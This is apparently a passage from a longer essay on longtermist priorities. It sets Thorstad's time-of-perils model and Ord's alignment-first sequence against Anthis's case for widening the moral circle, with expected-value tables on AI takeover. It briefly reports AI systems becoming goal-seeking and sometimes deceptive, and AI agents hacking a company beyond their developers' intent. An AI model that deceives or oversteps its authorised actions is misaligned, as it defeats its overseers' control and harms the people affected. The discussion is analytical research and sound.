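The most promising reply is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, humanity has gained the technology to destroy itself before learning to manage it, but if we survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low.

Thorstad adds this to the model. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk drops to *r*<sub>*l*</sub>. A safe world is worth *V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>)/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>, and cutting this century's risk by *f* now gains

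$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+r(1-r)^{N-1}f\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first part can never exceed *v*. Everything turns on the second, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. For *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5, the gain in centuries of value is:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
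| 0.1% | 80 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 135 | 0.5 |

The reply therefore has to assume both that the danger is short and that the world is extremely safe afterwards. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity is very unlikely to survive it, so the level of safety afterwards makes almost no difference. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and should spend heavily on surviving it, with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year and would do better to enjoy the time. For safety to last Bostrom's ten million centuries on average, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

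Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough for risk to fall that far, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Growing wiser might mean, for instance, acting as one world instead of as separate nations. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a unified world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. Thorstad thinks the required drop in risk is orders of magnitude greater than sevenfold.

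Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety as it gets richer, because further consumption matters less to people and they have more to lose. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger. Those who think the risk is high mostly fear new technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Governments also don't allocate resources well when the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

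Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that almost all existential risk comes from human activity. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a hostile superintelligence in control of Earth, and thinks that people able to engineer a lethal pandemic could probably also put it on a spaceship.

He leaves aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every risk. This is a considerable gap, since the proposal is one of the few that could plausibly both end the danger soon and make civilisation almost perfectly safe afterwards. Such an authority would also be a lock-in, because if it were stable enough to hold risk at one in ten million per century, it would be stable enough to preserve whatever values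 it started with. A defender of Bostrom's arithmetic who relies on this proposal therefore has to care a good deal about what those values are.

Others question how much the reply must prove. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, cites Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to think humanity's surviving a billion years very likely or very unlikely. It adds that constant risk may be lower than critics assume, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. A lower constant risk helps only modestly. In the basic model, if constant risk is ten times lower, each percentage-point cut in risk is about ten times as valuable, but the value of halving the risk is unchanged.

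The first point is stronger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 80 centuries, almost all of it from the case where risk falls. If the chance that risk falls is only one in a thousand, halving this century's risk is worth 1.3 centuries.

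## AI alignment first, moral questions later: Ord's sequence

Reducing existential risk may be astronomically valuable only if the dangerous period ends, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a way to end it. Ord recommends that humanity first reach safety (existential security), then take its time to work out which futures would be best (the long reflection), and only then build one (achieving our potential). Because he considers unaligned AI the largest single danger, his plan makes alignment one of the highest priorities and leaves the hardest moral questions to people who will have more time for them.

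### Safety, then reflection

Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Getting there means dealing with immediate threats, and also building norms and institutions that stop later threats from getting out of hand. A fairly low but constant risk isn't enough. *What is existential security* reproduces his example of a civilisation that gets its risk down to 1% per century and keeps it there, which would last only another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk is instead a tenth lower than the one before, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

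$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots\approx 0.905$$

because the risks of 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on add up to only 10%. (A constant risk would also do if it were tiny. One in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1% over a trillion years.)

Ord thinks this decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it looks. An institution that investigates new dangers can lower the risk for many centuries at once, and the supply of dangerous new technologies may eventually run out. These are reasons to think risk could decline, but they don't show that it would fall as far as Thorstad's calculation requires.

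The long reflection comes next. Ord observes that moral philosophers have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and have hardly begun to compare very good futures. People would also need science, economics and political theory to work out which futures are feasible. When an interviewer asked whether this would just look like politics, Ord agreed that current political debate falls well short of what he has in mind, a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years.

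By Ord's figures, humanity would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could reach out of range each year, so ten thousand years of reflection would forfeit about two millionths of humanity's potential. If that reflection made the eventual future even 1% better, the gain would be about 5,000 times the loss. Ord accepts that people could usefully start reflecting now, but he regards getting to safety as more urgent.

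Ord's sequence still requires answering some moral questions early. His existential catastrophes include an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but gets stuck in a form with little or no value. Preventing a permanent slave society of digital minds would therefore be part of reaching safety, and this requires recognising that such a society is a dystopia. Ord postpones the choice among futures that are at least tolerable.

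### Ord's estimates, and how he has revised them

In 2020, Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He returned to them in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Source of risk | Ord's guess in 2020 | His view in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
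| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord puts the total existential risk from all sources at about one in six. By his estimates, eliminating the existential risk from nuclear war would reduce the total by a tenth of a percentage point, and so would lowering the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. Ord doesn't conclude that everybody should work on AI, since it also matters how tractable and neglected each problem is and what a person is good at.

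Ord says his estimates are judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show "the right order of magnitude", and adds that readers might still anchor on them too strongly. Ord usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. His estimates for AI and pandemics differ by only about a factor of three, so they distinguish AI from nuclear war much more securely than from pandemics.

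Some people who study these risks think Ord's one-in-ten estimate is too high, and others think it is too low. One researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century between 0.1% and 1%. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* contrasts his figure with the much gloomier view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The title wrongly describes his figure as the likelihood of extinction. It is the likelihood of existential catastrophe, which also includes an AI takeover that people survive.

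By 2024, Ord thought none of the numbers had changed much. He saw some good news about AI. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and had no information about human values, while language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. As Ord puts it, the challenge has shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care. Governments had also started to take the danger seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other, which gave them a reason to cut corners on safety.

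Ord had also been reassured that language models aren't inherently agents (systems that pursue goals through their actions). But according to the summary of the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he now says that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, has made them goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive. On a podcast from The Generalist, he still puts the total risk this century at roughly one in six.

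### What alignment adds

A probability of takeover doesn't settle how much alignment is worth. Let *p* be the probability that misaligned AI takes over, *H* the expected value of the future if humans stay in charge, and *T* the expected value of the future after a takeover. The expected value of the future is (1 − *p*)*H* + *pT*. If alignment work lowers *p* by Δ and changes nothing else, the gain is

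$$\Delta\,(H-T)$$

The table uses illustrative values, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 and painless extinction is worth 0. It shows the gain from reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point, first if the human future is fairly good and then if it is disappointing.

| What follows the takeover | *T* | Gain if *H* = 40 | Gain if *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die and nothing of value follows | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
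| Humans survive without power, and the AI creates nothing else of value | just above 0 | about 0.4 | about 0.1 |
| The AI's own civilisation goes fairly well | 30 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| The AI's civilisation contains vast suffering | −40 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If misaligned AI would kill everyone and nothing of value would follow, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth exactly as much as reducing the risk of extinction from any other cause by one percentage point. Most people who discuss alignment have had something like this case in mind.

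On the total view, human survival without power looks almost as bad as extinction. A few billion people on one planet are a tiny share of what a civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> star systems could contain, so MacAskill and Assadi count their panda scenario, in which AI keeps humans alive but powerless, as an existential catastrophe. But someone who counts only people alive today would see a big difference between the two outcomes. If the AI treats people well, all eight billion could live on, and alignment would mainly protect their freedom.

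The calculation changes most if the AI's own future has value, as it might if its systems have experiences and their lives go well. Greaves's definition already allows for a takeover of roughly this kind that isn't an existential catastrophe. If such a future would also be better than the one humans would build, alignment work makes the expected future worse (the −0.2 in the table). Nobody knows how likely that is. It depends on whether the machines would be conscious and what they would want, and a misaligned AI could equally create miserable sentient workers for some pointless project.

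*H* is equally uncertain, because it depends on whose intentions the AI serves. An AI perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator could give him permanent power. Suppose there is a 70% chance that aligned AI serves people who would produce a future worth 55, and a 30% chance that it serves people who would produce one worth 5. *H* is then 40. Raising the 70% to 71% adds 0.5 to *H*. If the chance of takeover is one in ten, this adds 0.45 to the expected value of the future, slightly more than the 0.4 gained by cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the table's first row.

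Safety researchers sometimes call the question "aligned with what?" secondary, since the answer is useless if nobody can align AI at all. That is correct, but the value of alignment also depends on the answer, because aligning AI is no better than extinction if the people in charge would waste the future.

### The case for leaving values until later

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the argument for postponing other problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over, and work on anything else will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems. Either way, alignment is the work that matters now.

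They accept that it is often right to leave work until AI can do it. Someone who expects AI to transform drug discovery soon has little reason to spend a fortune searching for new drugs by hand, since AI will find far more. Moral philosophy may be similar, because an AI system could cover in an afternoon the work on population ethics that took a philosopher a whole career. Ord's point about delay also supports waiting, since a civilisation that is safe and still free to change its mind loses very little by thinking for longer.

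Jacy Reese Anthis, who ranks widening the moral circle above alignment, replies that people may not remain free to change their minds. AI designers might fix a system's values permanently, or make them independent of what anyone else thinks. Humanity might send out settlers so fast that later moral discoveries could never reach them. Or society might become so large and scattered that a social movement could no longer change it. He also doubts that we can handle alignment and rely on future people to handle ethics, because keeping options open is valuable only if the people who inherit them use them well.

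Anthis concedes that if values remain open to change, advocates can lose the ground they have gained, whereas an AI system that is aligned and stays aligned doesn't need aligning again. The value of a campaign to protect digital minds therefore depends on when values become fixed. If AI fixes values in 2040, the beliefs people hold then may last forever, and a campaign that succeeds in 2035 could be enormously valuable. If values stay open for ten thousand years, hardly anyone will remember the campaign, and later thinkers can do the job better. Anthis guesses, from intuition, that rapid AI progress has a significant chance of fixing values, and the opposing guess is no better supported.

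Readers of *The Precipice* have also objected that people who build an aligned superintelligence to reach safety must give it some aims before the long reflection starts. With its help, the reflection needn't be long. Reaching safety may require other choices that are hard to reverse, such as policing every laboratory in the world. The world government that MacAskill and Assadi imagine, for example, would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make the future 5% worse. If the undiminished future is worth 100, the expected value falls from 99 to 95. Reaching safety first does more harm than good in this example because the safety measure decides part of what the reflection was supposed to decide.

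### Decisions that can't wait for better advisers

Some problems will arise before the AI that could solve them exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ambitious people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company. This could happen sooner than an AI takeover, since AI can more easily help people who already have some power than gain power from nothing. Once entrenched, these people would also control the more capable systems that come later, and would not use them to work out how to restore democracy.

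Other problems come later but have solutions available only now. The United States and China could agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. (The deal relies on governments being risk-averse, because an expected-value maximiser who thinks twice the resources are twice as good would be indifferent.) They would have to agree before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have any reason to share.

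Precedents are also set early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules on asteroid mining could later be extended to the ownership of star systems. Digital minds will have no legal rights by default, and almost nobody has worked out which rights would suit a being that can be copied or restored from a backup. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend researching this question first, because some rights might make an AI takeover easier, while others might give AI systems a peaceful alternative to one.

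The most direct exception to Ord's sequence concerns the instructions that developers write for AI systems. Suppose a company tells its AI to obey both the United States Constitution and the President. The company then has to decide how sure the AI must be before it refuses a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Developers can't postpone that decision until after superintelligence, because an AI that receives such an order earlier will either obey or refuse. They are also deciding whether future AI advisers will flatter politicians or challenge them, which affects how well any later reflection goes.

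MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human preferences, has limited value because both will probably arrive late. Much of ethics can presumably wait too. For example, we may not need to know whether short, ecstatic lives are better than long, contented ones until somebody is about to fill a galaxy with one or the other. The case for early work is strongest for questions that somebody will soon settle in a contract, a treaty or a training document, whether or not they have thought about them.

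In a 2026 guest post for the 80,000 Hours newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says moral error threatens more of the future's value than extinction does. He argues that nearly every society has committed atrocities without recognising them, so it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. He thinks factory farming may end once there is a cheap substitute, since nearly everybody dislikes the suffering it causes. He worries more about wild animals, because most people want nature to stay as it is, and no invention will change that by itself.

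He also doubts that better advisers would be enough. Most people who accept that they ought to give up meat keep eating it, and a president whose AI recommended filling the universe with happy digital minds would probably ignore the advice. If he is right, Ord's plan is weakest at the step from reflection to action. The historical record shows that moral errors are common, but many past societies eventually abandoned theirs, so his comparison with extinction depends on future errors becoming permanent. He thinks they may, because advanced AI could preserve today's institutions and values far longer than any earlier technology. Even someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone would then have a reason to work on it, and he suggests trying to build systems that reflect on morality and care about the answer.

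### How much time remains

In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. He means systems that could take over the world and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He calls this point "the deadline for alignment". He thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he can't rule out reaching the deadline within nine months.

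The uncertainty is partly about what today's systems can do outside well-defined tests. In an episode recorded the next day, Wiblin says that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. He lists the nature of this gap between test and real-world performance among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match humans.

Alignment is clearly unfinished. After Wiblin recorded that episode, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was nowhere near a takeover, but it suggests that developers don't yet know how to make their systems do only what they intend.

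A deadline nine months away would favour alignment work and decisions about how the next systems should behave, because a campaign to change public attitudes would hardly have begun. A deadline in 2038 would also leave time for treaties and social movements. Ord recommends that different people prepare for different dates.

Ord also wants to delay superintelligence. He favours a moratorium over a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. A moratorium could allow time for a long reflection before anyone builds a superintelligence, rather than afterwards with its help. It could also backfire, for example by leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ends.

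Ord's proposals for getting through the dangerous period now include moral persuasion. He told Wiblin that intellectuals around 1900 would have been astonished that humanity learned how to redesign its children and then mostly chose not to. He wants a similar taboo against research that makes an AI system's reasoning unreadable, since people can currently check much of that reasoning for signs of trouble. Such a taboo would be a change in values that had to take hold before humanity reached safety.

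## Moral circle expansion before AI alignment: Anthis's argument

Ord would leave most moral questions until humanity is safe. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), Anthis puts widening the moral circle ahead of aligning AI, though he calls this preference tentative. He co-founded Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to widen the circle. He gives two main reasons. First, he thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, which would make every kind of work on survival less valuable. Second, hardly anybody works on the moral circle with the far future in mind.

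### Fewer lives or worse lives

Anthis bases his argument on Sentience Institute's distinction between population risks (fewer lives) and quality risks (worse lives). Suppose a future would contain a trillion people whose lives are worth 10 units each. On the total view, a war that prevents half of them from existing and a regime that halves the value of every life would each remove five trillion units of value. Only someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better would count the prevented lives as a loss. The most extreme quality risks are s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far.

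Anthis treats alignment mainly as a way to prevent extinction, because he believes most people who worked on it feared something close to extinction. He admits that alignment doesn't always prevent extinction and misalignment doesn't always cause it. A misaligned AI might fill space with sentient beings, and an aligned one might end civilisation if its designers thought that even the best possible future was worse than none. His ranking also leaves out AI safety work aimed specifically at preventing astronomical suffering.

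### Why powerful minds might use weaker ones

Anthis thinks factory farming is unlikely to survive into the far future because it is an inefficient way to make food. He worries instead about more efficient systems that would use sentient beings in similar ways. Powerful beings might want weaker minds as workers to build and settle distant places, as subjects for experiments, or as participants in war games and safaris. They might also create minds that a rival cares about and threaten to torture those minds.

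In most of these cases the suffering would be useful, so nobody would have to be cruel for its own sake. Punishment may motivate a workforce better than reward does, and Anthis sees a hint of this in how animals evolved. An audience that enjoys watching good defeat evil needs characters who get hurt. The owners might also claim that the characters only simulate pain.

Some of the victims would be hard to recognise. Anthis imagines a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has experiences but no face. He puts the chance that the moral circle never includes all such minds at around 5–30%, but says he isn't prepared to justify the figure.

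An obvious objection is that an advanced civilisation would build tools that feel nothing, since a mining tool doesn't need to suffer. Alignment research might help with this, because engineers who understand their algorithms well could build a simple mining tool that is unlikely to be sentient, while those who don't might have to run it on a copy of a human brain. Anthis agrees that the drive for efficiency could make much suffering obsolete, but he is more sceptical about this than many optimists. He thinks people enjoy power over other sentient beings more than power over barren landscapes, and better engineering wouldn't remove that motive.

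In a draft research proposal, Michael Aird reconstructs the first premise behind Sentience Institute's strategy as the claim that it is plausible that the vast majority of all suffering and wellbeing lies more than a century ahead, in beings that people might care little about by default. This premise is easy to accept, but it is harder to accept that a campaign today can change how those beings fare.

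### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Anthis finds that moral circle work has a small advantage in scale. If the best possible future has a value of 100, extinction 0 and the worst future −100, preventing extinction can improve the outcome by at most 100, while a change in values could improve it by up to 200 by turning the worst future into the best. He gives this twofold difference little weight because causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. The advantage may also disappear under a different definition of alignment. If a misaligned AI bred a miserable workforce to make paperclips, alignment would also make the difference between a terrible future and a good one. The larger potential gain is also no help if moral circle work can hardly change the future.

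He also thinks moral circle work matters in somewhat more possible futures than alignment research does. If AI arrives slowly enough for developers to fix its faults as they go, or never reaches human level, alignment research makes little difference, but people will still decide how to treat other minds. But concern for others might not matter in a society where every being has equal power and can defend its own interests. It would also be irrelevant to an AI that ended up pursuing paperclips because of a programming error.

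Even partial success may be worth something. Anthis suggests that if AI arrives too soon for anyone to solve alignment, wider moral concern could still have a partial effect on the outcome more easily than alignment work could. This is plausible if "too soon" means twenty years, but not if it means Ord's nine months.

Alignment is slightly more tractable than moral circle expansion, and Anthis regards this as the best argument against his own ranking. He guesses that technical research is usually easier than social change, with exceptions. Silicon Valley has spent large sums on research with very little result, while small groups with little money organised revolutions in Egypt, Serbia and Turkey. Alignment researchers also had more results by 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a method for estimating the probability of unproved mathematical statements. Sentience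 Institute was a year old and had finished four projects, including a history of the British antislavery movement. Anthis attributes most of this difference to funding.

Either kind of work could backfire. Alignment research might make AI more capable and so lead to a dangerous system sooner, and a confrontational protest might put people off animal rights.

Neglectedness is the factor on which Anthis relies most, and the answer depends on what one counts. In 2018 he knew of one organisation in the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good) that explicitly aimed to widen the moral circle for the sake of the far future. That was his own. Numerous groups worked explicitly on alignment. But many people who favour moral circle work also want to fund campaigns for farmed animals, and including those changes the result. He cites these budgets for 2016:

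| Work counted | Budget in 2016 | What an extra $1 million would add |
|---|---|---|
| All AI alignment work | about $6.6 million | 15% |
| Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-recommended charities | about $7.5 million | 13% |

On the broader count, alignment was slightly more neglected than moral circle expansion. These figures are now ten years old, and they were so close that modest growth on either side could have changed the order, so a donor can't rely on them to decide where to give today. Anthis noted at the time that alignment budgets seemed to be growing faster.

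His argument from self-interest doesn't depend on any one year's budget. He expects moral circle work to stay relatively neglected because a misaligned AI threatens everybody, including the people who fund research, while the suffering of digital workers doesn't threaten potential funders. He also believes that a thoughtful newcomer can easily outperform the average advocate, because advocates have done little research on what works. His evidence is that effective altruists have been unusually successful at publishing books and opinion pieces, but this doesn't show that they can change a society's values.

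### Bias and intuition

Because evidence is scarce, Anthis lists personal traits that might bias people towards either cause. You may be biased towards alignment if you eat animal products, grew up without pets, loved science fiction, prefer mathematics to social projects, or like the thought of saving the world through brilliant research. You may be biased towards moral circle work if you are vegan, have activist friends, once dreamed of leading a movement, or have seen a lot of extreme suffering. Anthis originally favoured alignment. Thinking about speciesism (discrimination based on species) and his wish to agree with his friends led him to reconsider.

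Anthis thinks the biases towards alignment were the stronger ones in his community, and he may be right. But people's bias towards a conclusion doesn't make it false, and Anthis, a vegan who runs a moral circle charity, has biases too. He acknowledges that someone with different intuitions could read everything he wrote and disagree with every point without being open to much criticism.

### Would wider concern prevent many disasters?

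The most damaging reply to the essay is that wider moral concern is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good outcome. Kind designers can still build a terrible AI, because they might make a technical mistake, cut corners in an arms race, or be wrong about some other moral question. Designers who care nothing for animals might also build an AI that learns better values than theirs.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 possible futures are AI dystopias. Technical failures cause ten of them, races between developers cause five, selfish rulers cause three, and decent people who overlook digital minds cause two. Fully widening the moral circle would then prevent two dystopias, while fully solving alignment would prevent ten. These numbers are invented. The ranking depends heavily on how many dystopias come from decent people overlooking digital minds, and Anthis would put that number much higher.

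Critics also argue that advocacy matters only if the people who build advanced AI are open to persuasion, would not reach the same view without help, and do not build an AI that corrects their moral mistakes. One proposal for such an AI, coherent extrapolated volition, would have it do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If that worked, nobody would need to persuade the designers first.

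Anthis answers that reflection doesn't reliably lead to a wide moral circle, because its result depends partly on the values people start with. Philosophers who have thought about consciousness for years and agree about its basic nature still disagree enormously about how many beings matter, which gives this claim some support.

Some designs would build today's attitudes directly into an AI's goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences, so animals count only to the extent that humans care about them. Such a system would be well aligned and would treat hens about as well as the public wanted. Public attitudes would matter a great deal, but only if the alignment worked, because an AI that didn't follow its designers' intentions wouldn't reflect their compassion either.

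One can also accept Anthis's goal but doubt his methods. A campaign against battery cages aims to help hens soon, and it would be a coincidence if it were also the best way to protect digital minds. One critic suggested that if designers' attitudes matter most, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind might do more good than abolishing factory farming. Anthis feared that such direct approaches would seem aggressive and cause a backlash. He prefers to focus on farmed animals rather than pets because billions of ignored animals on farms are more like the future he fears. He and his colleagues had also considered founding their institute to work on digital sentience, but they expected such an organisation to struggle to attract attention and money. That is a good reason for a new charity to begin with farmed animals, but it doesn't show that concern for them will spread to digital minds.

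### Competing to spread values

If values may soon become permanent, everyone has a reason to promote their own. Libertarians could campaign for a universe without violations of property rights, and nationalists for one in which the flag is respected. Two groups that disagree about whether foetuses count morally could spend large sums on advertising campaigns that cancel each other out, when both might have preferred to spend the money on malaria nets. Preventing extinction seems to have far fewer opponents.

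Anthis replies that he never hears anyone say they like keeping their moral circle small. He thinks most people's narrow concern is a casual habit that they are happy to change, unlike their religion or their devotion to their families. This seems right about concern for dogs or cows in the abstract. He admits that people would resist including insects, and would resist including some simple computer programs even more. A company that has to pay more for its digital workers will probably object too.

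Trade may reduce the need to persuade most people. If a tenth of the people in a rich future care about digital minds, they could pay the rest to treat those minds decently, and raising that share to nine tenths would then change little. But this works only if decent treatment is cheap and the minority cares enough to pay for it. For the strangest minds, the share of people who care might rise only from 1% to 10%, and a campaign to bring about that increase could make a large difference.

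### What it means to widen a moral circle

The claim that the moral circle has grown can mean several things. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) say that a community's circle has expanded since some earlier time if a number of entities that then had less than full moral consideration now get more. This definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, and it counts gains without subtracting losses. If a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each, its circle has expanded by this definition, even though it cares about 800 fewer individuals.

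Dividing beings into those inside and those outside the moral circle is too simple, because someone may think that two beings both matter but not equally, as a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis points out. Psychologists measure these differences with a questionnaire called the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Anthis and Paez report that people usually put family and friends closest, with human strangers further out. Animals that people consider highly sentient rank above the natural environment, and those they consider less sentient rank below it. Only plants and villains rank lower, and an asteroid miner with no face would probably start near the bottom too.

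The most important distinction is between what people believe and what they do. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”*, mostly written in 2022, gives the example of John, who thinks animals don't matter but is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals matter but doesn't change how she lives. Her moral circle is wider than John's when measured by attitude but narrower when measured by behaviour. Susan also sincerely cares about animals, but her concern doesn't help them, because she thinks any life is better than none and so supports factory farming.

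### From attitudes now to the treatment of digital minds

Advocates who want to help digital minds in the far future have to influence whoever will then be in charge. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* describes a likely path in which attitudes today shape the attitudes of later decision-makers, which shape their behavior, which determines how other minds fare. The essay recommends concentrating on attitudes because later decision-makers will probably know more and have fewer practical constraints. For example, someone who eats meat today might stop if she could buy an identical product that had never been alive.

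That reasoning works well for food but less well for labour, because anyone who profits from sentient workers will still have a reason to ignore their interests, however rich and well informed society becomes.

A campaign to widen the moral circle also has to succeed at several steps. It has to change attitudes, the change has to extend to digital minds and last, and the people in charge have to act on it. If each of these four steps had an even chance, again only for illustration, the campaign would succeed one time in sixteen. Alignment research has to get through several steps as well. Somebody has to find a method that works, and whoever builds the first very powerful AI has to use it.

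Working with AI developers could be a more direct approach. If developers can align AI, they will have to decide whether an assistant should refuse when its owner tells it to torment a digital mind. Before releasing a very powerful system, they might ask it to predict the consequences, and they would have to choose whether to ask about animals and artificial minds. If alignment fails, their attitudes could still affect a few technical choices, such as whether to use methods that might require detailed simulations containing suffering minds. But competition and technical limits will probably determine most of an AI's design, and a careful developer will try not to impose personal values on the future.

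Advocacy can also make matters worse. If concern for animals becomes a badge of the political left, some people on the right may eat more meat to show which side they are on. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* even considers an AI that ends up with the opposite of the values its developers tried to give it. Trying to teach such an AI to care about animals could make it hostile to animals.

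Average concern can hide this sort of damage. Suppose that 90 people in 100 rate their concern for digital minds at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the other ten hate them and answer −3. The average is +0.6, which looks encouraging. If hatred does four times as much harm per point as concern does good, the weighted average is

$$\frac{90\times 1-4\times(10\times 3)}{100}=-0.3$$

Preventing a few people from becoming hostile might then be worth more than making many people slightly kinder.

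A society could also expand its moral circle too far, giving scarce resources to programs that feel nothing and leaving less for beings with a real claim. Anthis and Paez would handle this risk by weighting each moral theory by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that a system's pain matters as much as yours, it gets a tenth of the weight. They add that people have wrongly excluded others far more often than they have wrongly included them. But a company can copy a program a billion times, and a billion claims would carry great weight even at a tenth each, so wrongly including digital minds could do much more harm than past mistakes of this kind.

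### Whether concern spreads

The historical case for moral circle work relies heavily on the history of slavery. Anthis and Paez note that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found one of the first animal protection societies. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery and argued for women's equality and the moral consideration of animals. Success in one cause may prepare people for the next.

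These examples don't establish that. Compassionate people may simply join several causes, in which case abolition needn't have made anyone kinder to animals. Another common explanation is that growing wealth caused both changes, since people with enough to eat are freer to worry about others. Anthis and Paez answer that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807. That is good evidence that moral argument can defeat an economic interest, though sceptics point out that most of the Britons who supported abolition had little to lose from it. The trade's profits are weaker evidence that victory in one cause leads to victory in another.

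The psychological evidence has the same gap. Anthis and Paez cite research in which people with stronger prejudice against animals also tended to be more racist and sexist. One likely explanation is that some people prefer hierarchies in general, with their own group at the top. If that preference causes all of these attitudes, advocates might have to change the preference itself, and persuading people to care about caged hens may not do that.

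People's beliefs about animals can also differ widely from their behaviour. In a 2017 poll that Anthis and Paez cite, about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain as humans. Yet around 99% of American farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian stayed at about 5–6% from 1999 to 2018. The poll may overstate how much people care, since someone can agree that a hen feels pain without thinking that her pain should change what they eat. Worldwide, more than 100 billion animals live on factory farms. Anthis and Paez conclude that the moral circle people describe seems to be growing in some societies, while the circle revealed by their choices has clearly shrunk.

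A direct test would randomly assign people to hear a campaign about hens and later measure their concern for digital minds. *Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion* uses random assignment to test a related question, whether appeals to responsibility can extend concern to people in the distant future. Its three studies had 8,775 participants in total and a replication in five countries. Some participants played the leader of a committee that protects future generations. But people in the distant future are still people, and concern for them could grow without any increase in concern for hens or digital minds.

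### Whether the change lasts

Change in individuals doesn't always last. Many people who give up meat go back to it. But the research group Faunalytics found in 2014 that a significant number of former vegetarians and vegans were interested in trying again, so their attitudes may have lasted longer than their diets.

A small improvement in a society's values could still do a lot of good. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* gives a simple model of this. Suppose a campaign raises concern by an amount *k* in the first century. If values then change at random and are as likely to improve as to get worse, concern in every later century is on average *k* higher than it would have been without the campaign, so the total gain over *t* centuries is *tk*. The paper adds that the gain could become a loss if values later reversed.

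The result changes completely if societies drift back to their old attitudes. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the gain survives from each century to the next. The total is then

$$k(1+\rho+\rho^2+\cdots)=\frac{k}{1-\rho}$$

If 90% of the change survives each century, the total is 10*k*, however long civilisation lasts. If values wander randomly instead, the total over a million centuries is a million *k*, which is 100,000 times as much. A lock-in would make up most of the difference if it came early enough. If AI fixed society's values after one century, 0.9*k* would remain for as long as civilisation did. Anthis doubts that societies drift back in this way, but records covering a few centuries can't show whether a change in values will last for a million centuries.

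## Preventing extreme suffering first: Gloor's ranking

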